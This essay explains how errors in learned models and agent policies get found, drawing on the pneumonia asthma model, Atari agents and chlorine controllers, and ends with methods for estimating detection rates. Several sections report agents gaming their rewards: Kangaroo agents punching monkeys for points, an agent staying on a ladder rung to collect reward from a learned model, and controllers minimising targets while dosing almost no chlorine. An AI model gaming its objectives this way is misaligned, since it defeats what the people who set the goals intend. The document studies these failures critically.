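In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The system was a risk model rather than a policy, but hospitals were meant to use its predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the project.

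Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, a network tested on one dataset gave the patient who died the higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

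Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the records did die less often than average. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment more than offset the added risk. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Suppose 11% of all patients die. Asthma patients receive intensive care and 6% of them die, but 25% would die without it. A model fitted to the records correctly predicts a 6% risk of death for asthma patients. Sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8% would be a causal error, because it would withdraw the intensive care that kept the asthma patients' risk low, and 25% of them would die.

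The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. They could have removed asthma from the inputs or retrained the networks without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

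As with other causal errors, testing the networks on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Off-policy evaluation would at least have given a warning, because few asthma patients in the records went without intensive care, so an estimate for sending them home would have had a tiny effective sample size.

Someone could also have found the error by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" for each patient and checking whether the network's predicted risk fell. This test requires no readable rules, but someone has to think of testing asthma, whereas the rule learner's output included a rule about asthma without anyone having to look for one.

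### What the rules missed

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for ten pairs of features, and people can inspect every score as a graph. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (85.7% against 84.3% on the same measure). The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. The researchers suspected the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more intensive care. Caruana (2022) adds heart disease to the list.

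The rules from the 1990s did not reveal some of these patterns. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule learner produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural network had probably learned both patterns. In the best-known success of readable rules, the rules therefore revealed one error and missed at least two likely ones. The team still made the right decision, because it treated the asthma rule as a sign that the network might contain other errors. If the team had repaired only the asthma problem and used the network, the other patterns could have harmed patients.

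The graphs also revealed a problem with the data. Predicted risk did not vary for heart rates between 40 and 120, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored normal or unmeasured rates as 0, and 91% of patients had that value. If a hospital entered a real heart rate of 80, the model would have no training data for that value. Testing on ordinary records would not reveal this, because they also store normal rates as 0.

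To repair the model, Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma score or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But the records contain little information about how many asthma patients would die without intensive care, so the expert has to estimate the size of the increase.

Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana points out that the original model is correct for insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under usual care. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the prediction to change that care. Whoever approves the model should therefore state which decision it may be used for.

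### The wrong paddle in Pong

In the video game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents trained on named concepts instead of raw pixels. Software lists the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as the distance between the ball and a paddle. A network learns to play from these concepts, and the VIPER method then turns the network into a decision tree.

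The researchers followed the tree's decisions in Pong and found that it relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so the correlation between the vertical positions of that paddle and the ball is above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

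The researchers then hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing. These agents' scores fell to about the level of random play, as did those of ordinary neural networks trained on pixels. Reading the tree had led the researchers to this test, which provided the evidence about the pixel networks.

A network might also fail because a screen with one paddle looks unfamiliar. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping its movement after it returns the ball. Each frame looks normal on its own, but the opponent's position no longer indicates the ball's. Performance also dropped in this test.

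The pixel networks had seemed sound in other checks. They scored well in the normal game, and importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect a decision, highlighted the ball and both paddles. Such a map suggests that the agent is watching everything a good player should, but it does not show what the agent uses each object for.

The agents that use concepts were simple to repair. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agents, which could then play both the normal game and the version with the hidden opponent.

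Following the paddle wins points in the normal game, but it becomes a fault if people use the agent against an opponent that moves differently.

The same study describes a clearer error in the game Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo should climb to the top floor and rescue her child. The game awards more points for punching monkeys, so agents stayed at the bottom and punched them. They scored fairly high but did not finish the level. Adding a reward for getting closer to the child solved the problem. Counting completed levels or watching one game would have been enough to find this error without a readable tree.

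### Easier games, lower scores

The Pong result led to broader tests on altered games. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations of 16 Atari games, and the collection later grew to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or leave it about as hard. For example, one change stops all the cars in Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road.

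One study compared agents with about 130 people on 15 games and a modified version of each. People scored higher on the modified version in 13 of the games. The agents' scores mostly fell, and even the most robust pixel-based agent lost more than half its performance on ten games. The decision trees built from named concepts did better, losing less than 30% on nine games. Color changes hardly affected agents that work from a list of objects, but most gameplay changes still affected them. Making a policy readable therefore doesn't stop it from learning shortcuts.

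The human players all played the altered game last, after 25 to 30 minutes on the original, so practice may explain part of their improvement. It does not explain the agents' losses, since the agents had finished learning before the test.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a set of Atari games so that researchers can change the rules directly. Agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games again performed worse on most variations, including some that simplified the game. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues also warn that a lower score doesn't prove an agent had learned a shortcut if the variation changes the goal or the best strategy.

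Tests like these don't require an explanation of the policy, and they can find errors that inspection misses. Their main limit is that someone has to choose which changes to test. Researchers had used Pong for years before a decision tree led them to try hiding the opponent, even though that test seems obvious now.

### Chlorine in drinking water

A simple comparison exposed an error in a recent application of ESP. Water companies add chlorine to kill germs, but too much is harmful. In a 2025 competition, teams had to control five chlorine stations in a simulated pipe network and keep concentrations between 0.2 and 0.4 milligrams per litre. The controllers also had to limit infections and cost, spread the chlorine evenly and avoid sudden changes in dose.

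Monsia, Francon and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems*, entered controllers evolved for only two of these five goals, cost and the concentration limits. Their chart of the results shows a clear trade-off between the two, but it rescales each objective to the range found among the controllers, which can make a tiny difference look like a real choice. In the final evaluation, violations of the limits ranged only from 0.173 to 0.175, and the team acknowledged "little, if any learning" on that goal.

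The team's follow-up, *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, evolved controllers for every goal except infection risk, which was left out because random contamination made it hard to calculate during the search. The team then tested the controllers in the full simulator on three days that neither the search nor the surrogate had used, and compared them with constant doses. Lower numbers are better in every column.

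| Controller | Violations of the limits | Chlorine used | Infection risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant dose, 0.3 mg/L | 0.114 | 1,296 | 5.160 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.114 | 3,637 | 5.160 |
| Evolved on one combined score | 0.113 | 3,456 | 5.160 |
| Evolved with goals added in stages | 0.463 | 484,300 | 3.627 |
| Constant dose, 250 mg/L | 0.840 | 1,080,000 | 3.612 |

The second and third controllers had learned to add almost no chlorine. Their average dose works out to about 0.8 mg/L per station, when the maximum was 10,000, and they protected people no better than a constant, very small dose. Without the constant doses in the table for comparison, their low violation and cost figures would have looked like success.

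The two controllers probably collapsed to adding almost no chlorine mainly because infection risk was not among the search's goals. The team instead blames the noisy combined score and prefers the controller evolved in stages. The collapsed controllers beat that one on all four goals the search was given, including evenness and smoothness, and are worse only on infection risk. The water entering the network already contains 0.4 to 0.6 mg/L of chlorine, so adding almost none keeps concentrations fairly close to the limits. A better search might therefore find the same useless strategy more reliably. The team had already noticed earlier controllers drifting towards it, and had penalised too little chlorine five times as heavily as too much.

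Plotting the doses would also have revealed this problem, and a water engineer using a scratchpad would probably have noticed it. An uncertainty estimate would not have revealed it, because the surrogate does not predict infections.

The preferred controller looks better than the constant dose of 250 mg/L, with nearly the same infection risk and less than half the chlorine. A constant dose of about 112 mg/L would be a fairer comparison because it would use as much chlorine as the controller, but the team did not report one. The test also covers only one three-day scenario.

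After retraining on the controllers' results, the surrogate predicted much smoother chlorine levels than the simulator produced, which may be another warning sign. The team sees this as helpful because it encourages steady doses, but a surrogate that smooths out spikes may also underestimate how often chlorine exceeds the limit.

### Good scores that didn't last

A policy can pass a check that contains the same error as the policy's training. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents learned Atari games from a learned model of the reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The model rewarded getting close to the key, so the agent stayed on the top rung and collected that reward indefinitely. In Private Eye, an agent moved back and forth under a suspect's window without catching the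 suspect. Both agents did well according to the learned model, but the error is immediately clear from the games' own scores, which the model was supposed to predict.

Other failures come from events that no earlier record contains. The pandemic models, for example, made poor predictions for the omicron variant. Tests on past cases could not have revealed this weakness in advance, but a test with an invented, much more infectious variant might have.

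### Why cases don't give a detection rate

Such cases do not show that readable rules or altered tests usually work. That would require knowing what share of all errors these checks find, and the errors they miss mostly go unrecorded. The chest-pain pattern in the pneumonia data, for example, is known only because researchers returned to the same patients with a better model about twenty years later.

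Publication makes the distortion worse. Let d be the true detection rate, a the chance that someone publishes an error the check found, and b the chance that a missed error comes to light later and someone publishes it. Among published cases, the check appears to find the share

d × a / [d × a + (1 − d) × b]

Suppose a check finds 30% of errors. If half of the errors it finds lead to a publication, but only 1 in 70 of those it misses do, the detection rate calculated from published cases will be 94%. That rate would be correct only if found and missed errors were equally likely to lead to a publication, and nobody knows either probability.

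The share of published checks that found errors is unlikely to equal the share among all checks. Developers of a readable method want examples of errors it revealed, while a company that announces a success, as Google did with AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula, has less reason to describe a formula it withdrew. Famous systems, such as the AI Clinician, also attract more scrutiny. In the tests on altered games, Blüml and colleagues chose their 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them. Those results show that shortcuts are common enough to find, but not what share of changes would make an agent fail.

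### A record that could give one

To measure a detection rate, an organization would have to register every policy before the review starts, including those in which reviewers find nothing. For each policy, the record would need:

- the exact version and the decisions it may guide,
- the checks applied, who carried them out and how long they took,
- every warning, written down before anyone knows whether it is right,
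- what the organization changed as a result, and
- any fault that appears later, with a fixed period of follow-up.

Estimating what share of faulty policies a check catches would also require a much more thorough audit of a random sample of the policies that passed. Suppose a check flags 100 of 1,000 policies, and 60 of those turn out to be faulty. An audit of 100 of the 900 that passed then finds 16 faulty ones. This suggests that about 144 of the 900 are faulty, so the check caught 60 of roughly 204, or 29%. It also wrongly flagged 40 of about 796 sound policies, or 5%.

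If a full audit costs too much, two separate checks can give a rough estimate of how many errors remain unfound. Suppose reviewers reading the rules find 12 errors in a policy, a second team testing altered conditions finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. The reviewers found 6 of the second team's 10 errors, which suggests that they find about 60% of all errors. The total would then be about 20, since 12 is 60% of 20. Together the two teams found 16 different errors, so about four would remain.

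This calculation assumes that an error found by one team is no easier than average for the other to find. But both teams tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so the number remaining is usually higher than the estimate. If both teams judge outcomes with the same surrogate, the estimate will also leave out any errors that don't show up in the surrogate.
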